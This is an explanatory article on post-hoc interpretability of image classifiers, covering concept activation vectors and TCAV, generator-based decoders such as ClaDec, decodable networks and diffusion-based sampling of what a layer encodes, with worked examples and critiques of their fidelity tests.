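# Explaining neural networks by decoding layer activations and finding directions with generators

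## Layers, activations, directions and generators

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and produces another, and the numbers it produces for a given input are its activations. An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel as input and outputs a score for each class, such as "sandal" or "bag". Training adjusts the network's constants to make these final scores accurate. It does nothing to make the intermediate activations readable, so a person learns very little by looking at them directly.

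Researchers in explainable AI try to make neural networks understandable. Some design networks whose inner quantities have a meaning from the start, for example by tying each unit of one layer to one named property. Others work post hoc, which means they explain a trained network without changing it. The usual reason for working post hoc is that networks designed to be readable often perform worse, according to Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019) in *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*. The drawback is that a post-hoc explanation is built separately from the network and can be wrong about it. An explanation's fidelity is how accurately it reflects what the network does.

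One family of post-hoc methods uses generators, which are models that produce an image or text from a code. These methods investigate what a layer's output contains and which directions in the space of its possible outputs have a meaning that a person can name.

### Cutting a classifier in two

To study one layer, researchers split the network in two after it. The first part, up to layer L, turns an input x into activations L(x). The second part, h, turns those activations into class scores, so the whole classifier is f(x) = h(L(x)), and the score for class k is hₖ(L(x)). The split can come after any layer, and *E-TCAV* (2026) also treats the division as arbitrary. Because h receives only the activations, two images with identical activations at the split get identical scores, however different they look.

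The small network used for the experiments in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022) is a practical example of what activations look like. Its inputs come from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 grey images of clothing in ten classes, which Schneider and Vlachos enlarged from 28×28 to 32×32 pixels. The network has eight convolutional layers, each of which slides small 3×3 filters across its input. Each filter produces one grid of numbers, called a channel. The grid's width and height halve where the filters move two positions at a time. After each convolution, the network rescales the results and sets negative values to zero.

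| Stage | Width × height × channels | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 32 × 32 × 1 | 1,024 |
| Convolution 1 | 16 × 16 × 32 | 8,192 |
| Convolution 2 | 8 × 8 × 64 | 4,096 |
| Convolution 3 | 8 × 8 × 128 | 8,192 |
| Convolution 4 | 4 × 4 × 128 | 2,048 |
| Convolution 5 | 4 × 4 × 256 | 4,096 |
| Convolution 6 | 2 × 2 × 256 | 1,024 |
| Convolution 7 | 2 × 2 × 512 | 2,048 |
| Convolution 8 | 1 × 1 × 512 | 512 |
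| Final layer | 10 class scores | 10 |

The first layer outputs eight times as many numbers as the image has pixels, so the network does not simply compress the image step by step. The record of position does shrink, and after the eighth convolution no grid is left, only 512 numbers for the whole image. The final layer reduces those to ten. If the network is cut after convolution 8, L(x) is the list of 512 numbers and h is the final layer.

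The kind of information also changes from layer to layer. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) maps the layers of InceptionV1, a much larger classifier trained on photographs. Its early layers represent textures and simple patterns, its middle layers represent things that many classes share, like eyes, leaves and water, and its last layers correspond to the classes. For example, a middle layer represents sand and water separately, and both count towards the class "sandbar". In a late layer, the two seem to have merged. Someone looking for "water" on its own would therefore do better to search a middle layer.

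### Activation space and concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, flatten a layer's output grid into one vector of width × height × channels numbers. The space of all such vectors is the layer's activation space. For convolution 8 in the table, this space has 512 dimensions, and each image of a shoe or a shirt corresponds to one point in it. A direction is a vector v in this space. Moving along it means replacing L(x) with L(x) + εv, for some step size ε, and feeding the result to h to see which scores change. A single neuron is the special case in which v has a one in one place and zeros everywhere else. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, sort explanation methods into those that interpret single neurons and those that interpret a whole layer.

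A concept is a property that a person can name, such as "snow" or "striped". *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as a function that assigns each input a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). This definition does not refer to the network, so a layer's activations may not track the concept, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

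To find out, Kim and colleagues use a concept activation vector, or CAV. An analyst collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a second set of random images. In some of their tests, 30 pictures of the concept were enough. The analyst runs both sets through the network up to layer L, records the activations, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier's boundary in activation space is flat, and the CAV is the vector of length one that is perpendicular to it and points to the concept's side. *ConEx* (2026) instead subtracts the mean activation of the images without the concept from the mean activation of the images with it. With either method, the vector depends on which images serve as counterexamples, and *Concept activation vectors* (2025) describes that choice as rather arbitrary.

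With a CAV v in hand, one can measure how sensitive the score of class k is to the concept for a given image x. The measure is the directional derivative, the rate at which the score changes for a very small step along v:

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [hₖ(L(x) + εv) − hₖ(L(x))] / ε = ∇hₖ(L(x)) · v

The gradient ∇hₖ contains how fast the score rises with each activation, and the dot product adds up these rates, weighted by the components of v. For example, if a layer has only two activations, with a gradient of (2, −1) and a CAV of (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and a step of 0.1 towards the concept raises the score by roughly 0.04.

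TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) calculates the share of images of each class k for which S(x) is positive. A score near 1 for "striped" and "zebra" means that a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score for almost every zebra picture. A score near 0 means that the step lowers the zebra score for almost every picture, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) explains. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), which used 1,000 classes of photographs, the concept "dog" had clearly positive scores for the dog classes and scores close to 0.5 for most of the others. Because TCAV counts only the sign of S(x), a class can have a score of 1 even if the effect is too small to matter.

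Any set of images yields a CAV, even a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random counterexamples, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. In one network, the test removed vectors for "dotted" that had scored high for zebras. To check the method against a known answer, they also trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions indicated whether it relied on the image or the words. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely matched these results.

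A linear classifier that separates the two sets well is evidence that the layer encodes the concept, but not that the score depends on it. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) uses the gradient to test for this influence separately in a model that grades language learners' speech. Even if a CAV passes both tests, the TCAV score does not show whether something besides stripes also changes along v. A model that can generate images is useful for checking this.

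### Autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models

A generator turns a vector, called the latent code, into an image or text. The space of all its codes is its latent space, which has directions, like activation space. A step along a direction in an image generator's latent space changes the image, so anyone can see its effect, while a step in a classifier's activation space changes the classifier's scores.

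An autoencoder consists of two networks trained together. The encoder turns an input x into a code z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximate copy x̂. Training reduces the distance between x and x̂, for example the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² (*Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer*, 2018). The copies tend to be blurry. Decoding a mixture of two codes, (1 − α)z₁ + αz₂, gives an output between the two originals. In *From Points to Spheres* (2025), a handwritten 7 changes smoothly into an 8 as α goes from 0 to 1. In the same experiments, small shifts of a 128-number code hardly altered the image, while large ones degraded it and could turn it plain black. Training fits the decoder only to codes that the encoder produces for real images, so there is little reason to trust its output far from those codes.

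In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) describe a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains a generator G against a discriminator D. G turns random numbers z into an image, and D estimates the probability that an image comes from the training data. D is trained to maximize the average of log D(x) over real images plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones, and G is trained to minimize the same quantity. The numbers z are the image's code, which can be short. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) generated 64×64 pictures of bedrooms from 100 numbers. When they moved z gradually from one random point to another, every picture along the way still looked like a bedroom, and in one series a room without a window gradually gained a huge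 one. They also added and subtracted codes of faces. The results were unstable when they used one example per concept, but averaging the codes of three examples worked, an early sign that a direction in latent space can stand for a concept. A basic GAN has no encoder, so finding the code for an existing photograph takes extra work.

Lu's *Generative Models* (2026) calls diffusion models "the driving force behind today's state-of-the-art generative systems". They are trained on real images with added noise. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write the noisy image at step t as xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε, where x₀ is the original, ε is random noise, and αₜ falls towards zero as t grows, until hardly any of the original remains. A network learns to predict ε from xₜ. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in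 steps, as many as 1,000 in the original scheme. The starting noise is the natural candidate for a latent code, but it is as large as the image. A 64×64 colour picture needs 12,288 numbers, compared with the 100 that Radford and colleagues use. The original scheme also adds fresh noise at each step, so one starting point can lead to many pictures, and *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022) concludes that no single latent space exists in that case. Song and colleagues leave out the fresh noise, so the same trained network produces one fixed image from each starting point, and mixing two starting points gives a meaningful picture in between.

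Researchers can also intervene inside the denoising network. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) applies directions to the network's narrowest layer. For a 256×256 image, this layer has 512 × 8 × 8 = 32,768 activations at each step, which also serve as a latent code. According to *SCALEX* (2025), meaningful directions are harder to find in diffusion models than in GANs because generation takes many steps and several inputs steer it.

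### From single neurons to whole layers

Generators came into explanation through activation maximization, an older technique in which the analyst picks a neuron, starts from a random image and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. The resulting image should show what the neuron detects, but it is often unlike the network's usual inputs, because very strange images can also produce high activations. Mishra and colleagues search the latent space of a GAN instead of the pixels. They look for the code z that maximizes a(G(z)) + λ log p(z), where G is the GAN's generator, a is the activation and the second term favours codes that are likely under the GAN's noise distribution. Their classifier detected singing in music, and their GAN produced spectrograms (pictures of sound) from 128 numbers. The spectrograms that raised the classifier's output showed features of a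 voice.

Neurons rarely work in isolation, so researchers moved on to studying combinations of them. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes how they took the combination that a real input produces, L(x), and searched for an image that reproduces it. That search has to be repeated for every activation vector. In *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, Schneider and Vlachos (2020) replaced it with a decoder that they train once per layer and that then turns any L(x) from that layer into an image directly. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) studied directions without fixing a list of concepts in advance. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, they chose directions in a GAN's latent space by how little each disturbs one of the generator's layers, and asked people to describe what changed.

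## Training a decoder to draw what a layer encodes

Schneider and Vlachos's method, ClaDec (short for classifier-decoder), uses the first layers of a trained classifier as the encoder of an autoencoder and adds a new decoder after them. If the decoder can reproduce the outline of a shoe from a layer's activations but not the pattern on its fabric, the activations probably contain the outline and not the pattern. This is not certain, because the decoder also learns from its training images what shoes usually look like, so it can draw a typical outline even if the layer does not contain it.

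### The method step by step

ClaDec has four steps:

1. The analyst picks a layer L of a trained classifier and freezes the classifier, so that none of its constants change from then on.
2. The analyst runs many images x through the network up to L and trains a decoder D to turn the activations L(x) back into x. The images should resemble those that the classifier learned from.
3. The analyst trains a reference autoencoder with the same architecture, whose encoder never learns to classify.
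4. For a new image, the analyst compares three pictures: the input x, the reference autoencoder's copy x̂ᵣ, and the reconstruction from the classifier's activations, x̂ = D(L(x)).

Every decoder distorts images somewhat, and a person who saw only x and x̂ might blame the classifier for that distortion, so the reference copy is included for comparison. In pictures of handbags from Fashion-MNIST, Schneider and Vlachos found that both reconstructions lacked detailed textures, so their absence from x̂ is not evidence about the classifier. Grey tones survived in the reference copy but not in x̂. Since the architecture can reproduce grey tones, they conclude that the classifier relies on typical shapes instead.

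Training all this costs roughly as much as training the classifier did.

*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015), a close predecessor of ClaDec, trained decoders for each layer of AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The decoders took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for an earlier method that searched for a matching image each time. Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained autoencoders with the same architecture and used the gap in reconstruction error to estimate how much image information AlexNet loses because it is trained only to classify. Schneider and Vlachos later used the same kind of reference autoencoder in ClaDec, but included its reconstruction as an image in every explanation.

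The decoder's training minimizes a loss with two terms:

Loss(x) = (1 − α) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² + α · C(f(x̂), y)

The first term is the squared error, summed over all pixels i. The second is a standard classification loss C, which compares the frozen classifier f's scores for the reconstruction with the true class y. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0, the decoder learns only to reconstruct the input and needs no labels. With α = 1, it learns only to produce images that the classifier assigns to the right class, whatever they look like.

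### Squared error and averages

With α = 0, the best possible decoder has a simple description. Many images can lead to the same activations a, and the output with the smallest average squared distance to all of them is their mean:

D(a) = E[x | L(x) = a]

Dosovitskiy and Brox call this mean the expected pre-image. The pictures are blurred because the decoder averages. If a layer responds identically to bags with long handles and bags with short ones, the decoder outputs a faint mixture of the two. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) gives this explanation for the over-smoothed look of such reconstructions.

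Blur in a decoded picture can be informative. Schneider and Vlachos trained decoders on only about 2% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer. Some of the resulting pictures were faint overlays of sneakers and trousers, which suggests that these neurons did not distinguish the two.

They use a linear model that outputs a single number to motivate the comparison with the reference autoencoder. For example, suppose every input consists of two independent numbers with mean zero, x₁ with variance 4 and x₂ with variance 1. If the model outputs x₁, the decoder can reproduce x₁ exactly. It receives no information about x₂, so its best estimate of x₂ is the mean, zero, and the average squared error is the variance of x₂, which is 1. If the model outputs x₂ instead, the error is 4.

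The reference autoencoder can pass on any one combination of the two numbers. Training leads it to the combination that varies most (the first principal component), which here is x₁, and its error is 1. The reconstruction from a model that depends only on x₂ gets x₂ right but lacks x₁, which the reference reconstruction gets right. From this difference, the analyst correctly concludes that the model discards x₁. The model's reconstruction is worse overall than the reference, but more accurate for x₂, the only number the model uses. Schneider and Vlachos expect the same pattern in real classifiers.

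### Filling in what the layer does not contain

The conclusion was correct because x₁ and x₂ were independent, but properties of real images rarely are. If the two numbers have a correlation of 0.8 and the same variances as before, their covariance is 0.8 × 2 × 1 = 1.6, and the best linear estimate of x₁ from x₂ is 1.6x₂. This estimate has a variance of 1.6² = 2.56, so a decoder that receives only x₂ recovers 2.56 / 4 = 64% of the variance of x₁. With a correlation of 0.99, it would recover 98%. The picture therefore shows information about x₁, even though the layer doesn't use x₁ and changing it has no effect on the model's output.

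| What the encoder passes on | Error if independent | Error at correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 1 | 0.36 |
| x₂ only | 4 | 1.44 |
| Best combination (reference autoencoder) | 1 | 0.31 |

The reference autoencoder does not reveal the problem. Its encoder receives both numbers and passes on roughly 0.92x₁ + 0.40x₂, from which its decoder recovers about 99% of the variance of x₁. The analyst therefore finds x₁ in the input, in the reference copy and, less precisely, in the model's reconstruction. ClaDec's rule is to attribute a distortion to the classifier if it is absent from the reference copy. An analyst following this rule would infer that the model passes on a slightly blurred x₁, when it passes on none of it. The reference copy shows what the architecture loses but not what the decoder adds. Because the reference encoder does transmit x₁, the comparison cannot show how much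 of x₁ the decoder could have supplied by itself.

Dosovitskiy and Brox found a real case of this. Besides AlexNet, they decoded three hand-designed image descriptions, which record edges and local patterns. They computed these descriptions from greyscale versions of the photographs, so the descriptions contained no colour, but they trained the decoders to output colour images. The decoders often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly. They left some areas grey, such as people, and occasionally chose a wrong colour. The three decoders mostly agreed on the colours, so agreement between decoders is no evidence that the information was in the descriptions.

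Changing the input is a better test. In the linear example, if an analyst changes x₁ and holds x₂ fixed, the reconstruction stays the same, which shows that its x₁ came from the decoder. Dosovitskiy and Brox ran a similar test with brightness. One of their descriptions should contain no absolute brightness, but its decoder reproduced dark regions as dark. When they multiplied the input image by 10 and by 0.1, the reconstruction hardly changed, so the decoder had inferred the brightness from other features.

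They also recoloured a photograph of a red apple green or blue, and decoded AlexNet's last layer each time. The decoder reconstructed the colour precisely. Few apples are blue, so a decoder that relied on what apples usually look like would have got the blue one wrong. Unlike the hand-designed descriptions, AlexNet's class values contain information about colour.

Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025), in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, change the activations instead of the input. They studied SigLIP and SigLIP2, two networks that turn images into activations for other systems to use, and trained decoders for them on 115,000 photographs using only squared error. From pairs of images, one original and one with its red and blue channels swapped, they computed a single matrix that maps the original's activations to those of the swapped version. Applying this matrix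 to an image's activations produced a reconstruction with swapped colours. These colours are unusual for most scenes, so the decoder must have taken them from the activations. They also compared how well the two networks' activations can be decoded. SigLIP learned only to match images with texts, while SigLIP2 also learned tasks such as captioning and predicting hidden parts of an image. The reconstructions from SigLIP2 were significantly better at all four image sizes they tried. Both decoders have the same design and training data, so distortions common to both should largely cancel out, but a network can still score better because its activations are easier for this type of decoder to use.

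Filling in also affects how to read ClaDec's own pictures. Schneider and Vlachos decoded several layers of a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes. In the reconstructions of a misclassified photograph of a Black girl, the hair first took on a more common appearance, then the skin became lighter, and the last layer's reconstruction showed a white woman. Schneider and Vlachos conclude that the classifier does not use less common features, such as the girl's hair, to recognize a person. The averaging formula supports part of this conclusion, since the later layers apparently kept too little information about hair and skin to reproduce them. But the white skin need not come from the classifier. When activations do not determine skin colour, the decoder outputs the average of its training images, which depends on who appears in them. A recognizable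 feature in a reconstruction therefore does not prove that the layer encodes that concept.

### Results on Fashion-MNIST

To measure fidelity, Schneider and Vlachos trained two new classifiers of the same design to recognize clothing, one on the reference copies and the other on ClaDec's reconstructions. They reasoned that an accurate explanation of a good classifier should preserve what is useful for classifying, so the classifier trained on ClaDec's reconstructions should do better, even if those are poorer copies. They measured ease of reading by the reconstruction loss, assuming that people understand pictures more easily when these resemble familiar images.

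The tests in the version published in 2021 used VGG-5, a small convolutional classifier, and averaged five runs. Layer −1 is the last layer, and layer −5 is the furthest from the output:

| Layer | Reconstruction loss, ClaDec | Reconstruction loss, reference | Accuracy with ClaDec's pictures | Accuracy with reference copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 28.6 | 8.48 | 0.890 | 0.830 |
| −3 | 4.56 | 3.63 | 0.877 | 0.863 |
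| −5 | 1.93 | 1.87 | 0.878 | 0.875 |

The classifier's activations near the input can be decoded into almost as good a copy as the reference autoencoder produces. At the last layer, the loss is more than three times as high, but the decoded pictures make better training material. The difference in accuracy shrinks from 0.06 at layer −1 to 0.003 at layer −5, where it is smaller than the standard deviations between runs (0.007 and 0.005), so only the later layers support the argument.

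The reconstructed images agree with the numerical results. Those from later layers look more like typical members of a class and lack unusual details. When the classifier makes a mistake, the reconstructed object gradually changes across layers into a member of the wrong class. For example, the loop of a misclassified handwritten 9 opens a little more at each of the last layers until the image shows a 7. Comparing these images can help an analyst find the layer where an error begins.

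In a 2022 extended version, Schneider and Vlachos also tested whether people without training can describe such differences. They showed 59 participants Fashion-MNIST images paired with reconstructions and received 295 written answers. Two thirds of the answers mentioned the overall shape, 29% colour or grey tone, and 24% pattern or texture. When participants mentioned shape, they said more than 90% of the time that it had been preserved. Only 2% of the answers were wrong about what the pictures showed. The instructions had mentioned shape, texture and grey tone, which may have led more participants to mention them. The participants did not see the reference copies.

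The study showed that people can compare two pictures, but it did not test whether their descriptions were true of the classifier. One answer shows why this matters. The participant could not tell what the original image was, but said that "through AI I can easily tell that it's a dress". The reconstruction was easier to recognize than the original, so it contained something typical of dresses that the original lacked or showed less clearly.

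### Trading ease of reading for fidelity

The weight α is meant to let the analyst choose between pictures that are easy to read and pictures that reflect the classifier more strongly. These are the results for the VGG classifier, with α as in the loss given above:

| α | Reconstruction loss | Accuracy with ClaDec's pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 0.882 |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 0.901 |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 0.903 |
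| 1 | 285.5 | 0.903 |

Table 2 of the 2021 paper gives the same numbers with the α labels reversed. Its row labelled 1.0 has a total loss of 7.49, equal to its reconstruction loss, so the classification term had no weight. The labels contradict Equation 1 above and the paper's own text, where α = 0 gives about 88% and larger values give more than 90%. The 2022 version corrects the labels. One draft of the paper attaches α to the reconstruction term in the equation too, so the losses are the safest way to identify the rows.

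Raising α from 0 to 0.9 increases the reconstruction loss by about 11% and the accuracy by almost two percentage points. Above 0.9, accuracy barely changes while the pictures get much worse. Handbag handles, which vary a lot when α is small, become nearly uniform as α grows. At α = 1, people can no longer recognize anything in the pictures.

Schneider and Vlachos interpret larger values of α as higher fidelity, but there are two reasons to doubt this. First, the classification term compares f(x̂) with the true class y, not with the class that the network predicted for x. When the network misclassifies an image, the term pushes the decoder to draw the correct class, which hides the mistake instead of explaining it. Second, the term directly trains the decoder to make pictures that a classifier can sort correctly, which is also what the fidelity test measures, so a larger α raises accuracy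 almost automatically.

*Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations* (2026) uses the α = 1 extreme for a different purpose. Its decoder learns only from the loss of one frozen classifier, with no term for resemblance to the original image. The aim is to produce images that the classifier can still use but that keep few details other models could exploit. These images may carry everything the classifier needs, but in a form that doesn't suit a human reader.

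### What the accuracy test measures

The largest difference in the 2021 results, 0.89 against 0.83, comes from the last layer, where the fidelity argument is weakest. The activations there are ten class values. A decoder could simply find the largest value and output a stock picture for that class, such as the same sandal every time. A new classifier would quickly learn the ten pictures and match the original classifier's accuracy, about 0.90 in these experiments, easily beating the reference autoencoder. But the pictures would show only which class the network chose, not how it arrived at that choice.

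The reference autoencoder is also at a disadvantage in this comparison. It too compresses the image into ten numbers, but it is trained to reproduce as many pixels as possible correctly. Differences between similar classes can involve few pixels, so the autoencoder loses some of these differences. The result therefore shows, unsurprisingly, that class values distinguish classes better than ten general-purpose numbers do.

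Researchers have found the same weakness in explanations that select the most important parts of an input. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that when a method trains the selecting model together with the model that judges its selections, the selections can encode the prediction, and it introduces a test called EVAL-X to detect this. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how to trick that test. Its simplest method takes the predicted label and lists the words in the text that are most typical of that label in the training data. This uses nothing else from the model it is supposed to explain, but it scores close to the accuracy achieved with the full text. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation built from the predicted class can make this class look more likely than it is. ClaDec produces pictures instead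 of selections of words, and its decoder learns separately from the new classifier, but its test also rewards any explanation that reveals the predicted class.

It is less clear how far ClaDec's decoder goes in this direction. Schneider and Vlachos describe many last-layer reconstructions as blurry or as showing a different-looking, typical object of the same category, which is close to a stock picture. But class values can contain much more than the winning class. Dosovitskiy and Brox set AlexNet's five largest class values to zero and still obtained good reconstructions. When they kept only those five, they lost most of the image information, because the small values for the other classes carried it. However, AlexNet has 1,000 class values, and a network with ten has far less room for such detail.

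In the 2022 experiments, the last-layer result on Fashion-MNIST reversed with a larger classifier, VGG-11, with an accuracy of 0.905 for ClaDec's pictures and 0.917 for the reference copies. On CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-type classifier, ClaDec's pictures scored far below the reference copies at the last layer (0.389 against 0.508) but above them one layer earlier (0.602 against 0.532). Schneider and Vlachos attribute the drop to the last layer's few dimensions and its strong focus on separating classes. Together, the results moderately support the idea that middle and later layers keep information useful for classification, but they don't consistently support it for the last layer.

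Another experiment in the 2022 version gives a baseline for all these accuracies. Schneider and Vlachos applied ClaDec to classifiers that had trained for different lengths of time:

| Training epochs of the classifier | Accuracy of the classifier | Reconstruction loss, ClaDec | Accuracy with ClaDec's pictures | Accuracy with reference copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 5.45 | 0.850 | 0.886 |
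| 1 | 0.506 | 6.42 | 0.880 | 0.888 |
| 4 | 0.885 | 6.61 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| 64 | 0.904 | 6.08 | 0.895 | 0.889 |

An untrained network with random constants guesses at chance level, but its activations yield better reconstructions than those of the fully trained network. Random layers are known mathematically to preserve much of the distance between images, and training loses some of this to separate the classes. A sharp reconstruction is therefore not evidence that a network uses what is in the picture. A new classifier also reached an accuracy of 0.85 with the pictures from the untrained network. Most of the 0.895 reached after 64 epochs therefore reflects information that survives in almost any layers of this kind, and only the last 0.045 comes from what the classifier learned. Its advantage over the reference copies is 0.006.

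Another test in the same paper does involve the classifier's own decisions. Schneider and Vlachos covered a 12×12-pixel square of the image at each of 16 positions and recorded how much the reconstruction changed within the square. For the last layer of VGG-11 on Fashion-MNIST, the classifier's accuracy was 0.783 when they covered the square with the largest change and 0.907 when they covered the one with the smallest, so the reconstructions identified regions that mattered. Grad-CAM, a widely used method that highlights important regions of an image, showed no difference at that layer because the layer has no grid of positions left to highlight. Grad-CAM did better for several layers of the ResNet classifier. In early layers, ClaDec's measure can also highlight an irrelevant white background, because a grey square changes white pixels a lot.

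### Decodable networks

ClaDec leaves the classifier as it is. Wu, Goodman and Ermon (2021), in *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs*, instead train the classifier and the decoder together, so that the classifier learns activations that can be decoded. They call the result a decodable neural network, or DecNN. Training maximizes

log p(y | f(x)) + β · (1/L) · Σₗ log p(x | g(hₗ))

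where L here stands for the number of layers, hₗ for the activations of layer l, and g for a single decoder shared by all of them. The first term rewards correct classification and the second rewards good reconstruction from every layer, with β setting the balance. The method is therefore not post hoc. It cost no accuracy on images: a DecNN with eight layers of 128 activations reached 88.8% on Fashion-MNIST, and a standard network 87.7%. Training was slower, at 99 seconds per pass through the data compared with 13.5.

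The decoded pictures are similar to ClaDec's. A tank top turns into an ordinary T-shirt in later layers, and in a photograph of a celebrity whose hat the network failed to recognize, the hat fades into the background. Wu and colleagues warn against reading such sequences as a record of the network's reasoning, because the training objective does not require f(g(h)) to equal f(x). A reconstruction can resemble the input and still lead the network to a different output, in which case it poorly explains what the network did.

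Averaging alone can cause such a mismatch. If an input is +1 or −1 equally often and a layer computes its absolute value, the layer outputs 1 in both cases, so the decoder's best output under squared error is the mean, 0. Feeding this 0 back into the layer gives 0, not 1. With images, the loss counts every pixel equally, and a small error in a few pixels the classifier depends on can change the class while the picture looks almost perfect.

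The same warning applies to ClaDec with α = 0, and an analyst can check for the problem by feeding x̂ back into the classifier and comparing L(x̂) with L(x). Schneider and Vlachos tried training the decoder to make these activations match, in place of the classification term. The pictures were meaningful, but new classifiers trained on them were less accurate. This is weak evidence against the idea, because drawing the class does so much to raise accuracy on that test. Even if the activations match, the decoder may have filled in content. In the linear example, an input of (3, 1) yields the reconstruction (1.6, 1), and a model that depends only on x₂ gives the same output for both.

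Wu and colleagues had a similar doubt about one of their own experiments and checked the activations directly. They wanted a network to predict whether a person has a beard without using baldness, so they extended the training to keep a separate classifier from telling whether the person was bald from the decoded pictures. The decoder could have learned to fool that classifier while the activations still contained the information. They therefore froze the trained network and fitted a linear classifier for baldness to its last hidden layer. Its F1 score, which combines the share of bald people it finds with the share of its "bald" labels that are correct and has a maximum of 1, was 0.108, compared with 0.383 for a standard network. The layer itself had therefore lost most of the information about baldness that a linear classifier could use.

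## Using pretrained diffusion models as decoders

In the earlier example of a layer that computes absolute values, the decoder returned 0, although the input was always +1 or −1. A decoder that picks +1 or −1 at random always returns a possible input, and after a few draws an analyst can see that the layer preserves the size of the number but not its sign. Newer image decoders similarly return samples from p(x | L(x) = a), the distribution of natural images that produce the activations a, rather than the average E[x | L(x) = a].

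Dosovitskiy and Brox treat the amount of blur in an averaged picture as a measure of how much a layer discards. With sampling, the discarded information appears as differences between sharp pictures instead. If ten pictures decoded from the same activations all show a dog, but in a different pose each time, the activations probably specify the dog and not the pose. However, the training data normally contain only one image for each set of activations, so a decoder can do well by always returning the same picture for a given set. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* reports this problem for a decoder trained partly like a GAN, because nothing in its loss rewarded variety.

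### Separating what a layer represents from what it ignores

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, solve this by giving the discarded information a code of its own. Their method has four steps:

1. They train an autoencoder on images. Its code z = E(x) contains nearly everything about the image, including what the classifier's layer discards.
2. They train an invertible network t, which can run backwards without losing information, to turn z into a new code v with the help of the layer's activations: v = t(z | L(x)).
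3. Training makes v follow the same normal distribution whatever the activations are. Knowing v then reveals nothing about L(x), so v has to carry what L(x) lacks.
4. To decode activations, they draw a random v, run t backwards to get z = t⁻¹(v | L(x)), and pass z to the autoencoder's decoder.

Up to a constant, the loss for each image is ½‖v‖² − log |det ∇t|. The first term pulls v towards zero. The second term stops t from shrinking every code to zero, because the determinant of t's derivatives measures how much t stretches or shrinks the space around z. The autoencoder needs training only once, so analysts can use it to compare different layers and networks.

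Rombach and colleagues applied the method to FaceNet, a face recognition network, and drew 250 samples for each of 100 photographs. The variance between samples grew roughly exponentially with layer depth. Poses varied more in deeper layers, as one would expect of a network that identifies people from any angle, but glasses remained visible in the samples from every layer.

A feature can stay constant across samples without being in the activations, because the decoder may infer it from other features. In the earlier example of two correlated numbers, a sampler given only x₂ would vary x₁ with a standard deviation of 1.2 if the correlation were 0.8, but only 0.28 if it were 0.99. The evidence for glasses is stronger because Rombach and colleagues also edited the input. They replaced one property of a face at a time with that of another face and measured how far FaceNet's output moved. The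 average distance was 1.06 for gender and 1.00 for glasses, compared with 0.80 to 0.87 for hair colour, beard, age and smile. FaceNet may therefore fail to recognize people who put on glasses.

The samples can also look quite different from the input. When the input was a patch of pure texture, samples from the second-to-last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier showed complete objects of the matching class. When Rombach and colleagues changed an object's texture but kept its shape, the samples became unrecognizable. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures relied on shape instead. The decoder supplied the complete objects, but the experiment still shows that the ordinary network represents the texture much as it represents the object.

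Sampling matters most in late layers, which discard the most information. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of image quality, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. For AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the samples had an FID of 23.6, close to the 25.2 of the decoder from *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*. For AlexNet's final output, the samples had an FID of 27.4, and the decoder's images had 352.6.

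### FeatInv

Diffusion models are well suited to sampling because each new starting noise leads to a new picture. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) trained one to decode 2,048 pooled activations from ResNet-50 networks, each the average of one channel over all positions in the image. These networks learn without labels, with the help of a small extra network that users normally discard after training. Samples decoded from the main network's activations shared the original image's general content and context, while samples decoded from the extra network's output shared only the general content.

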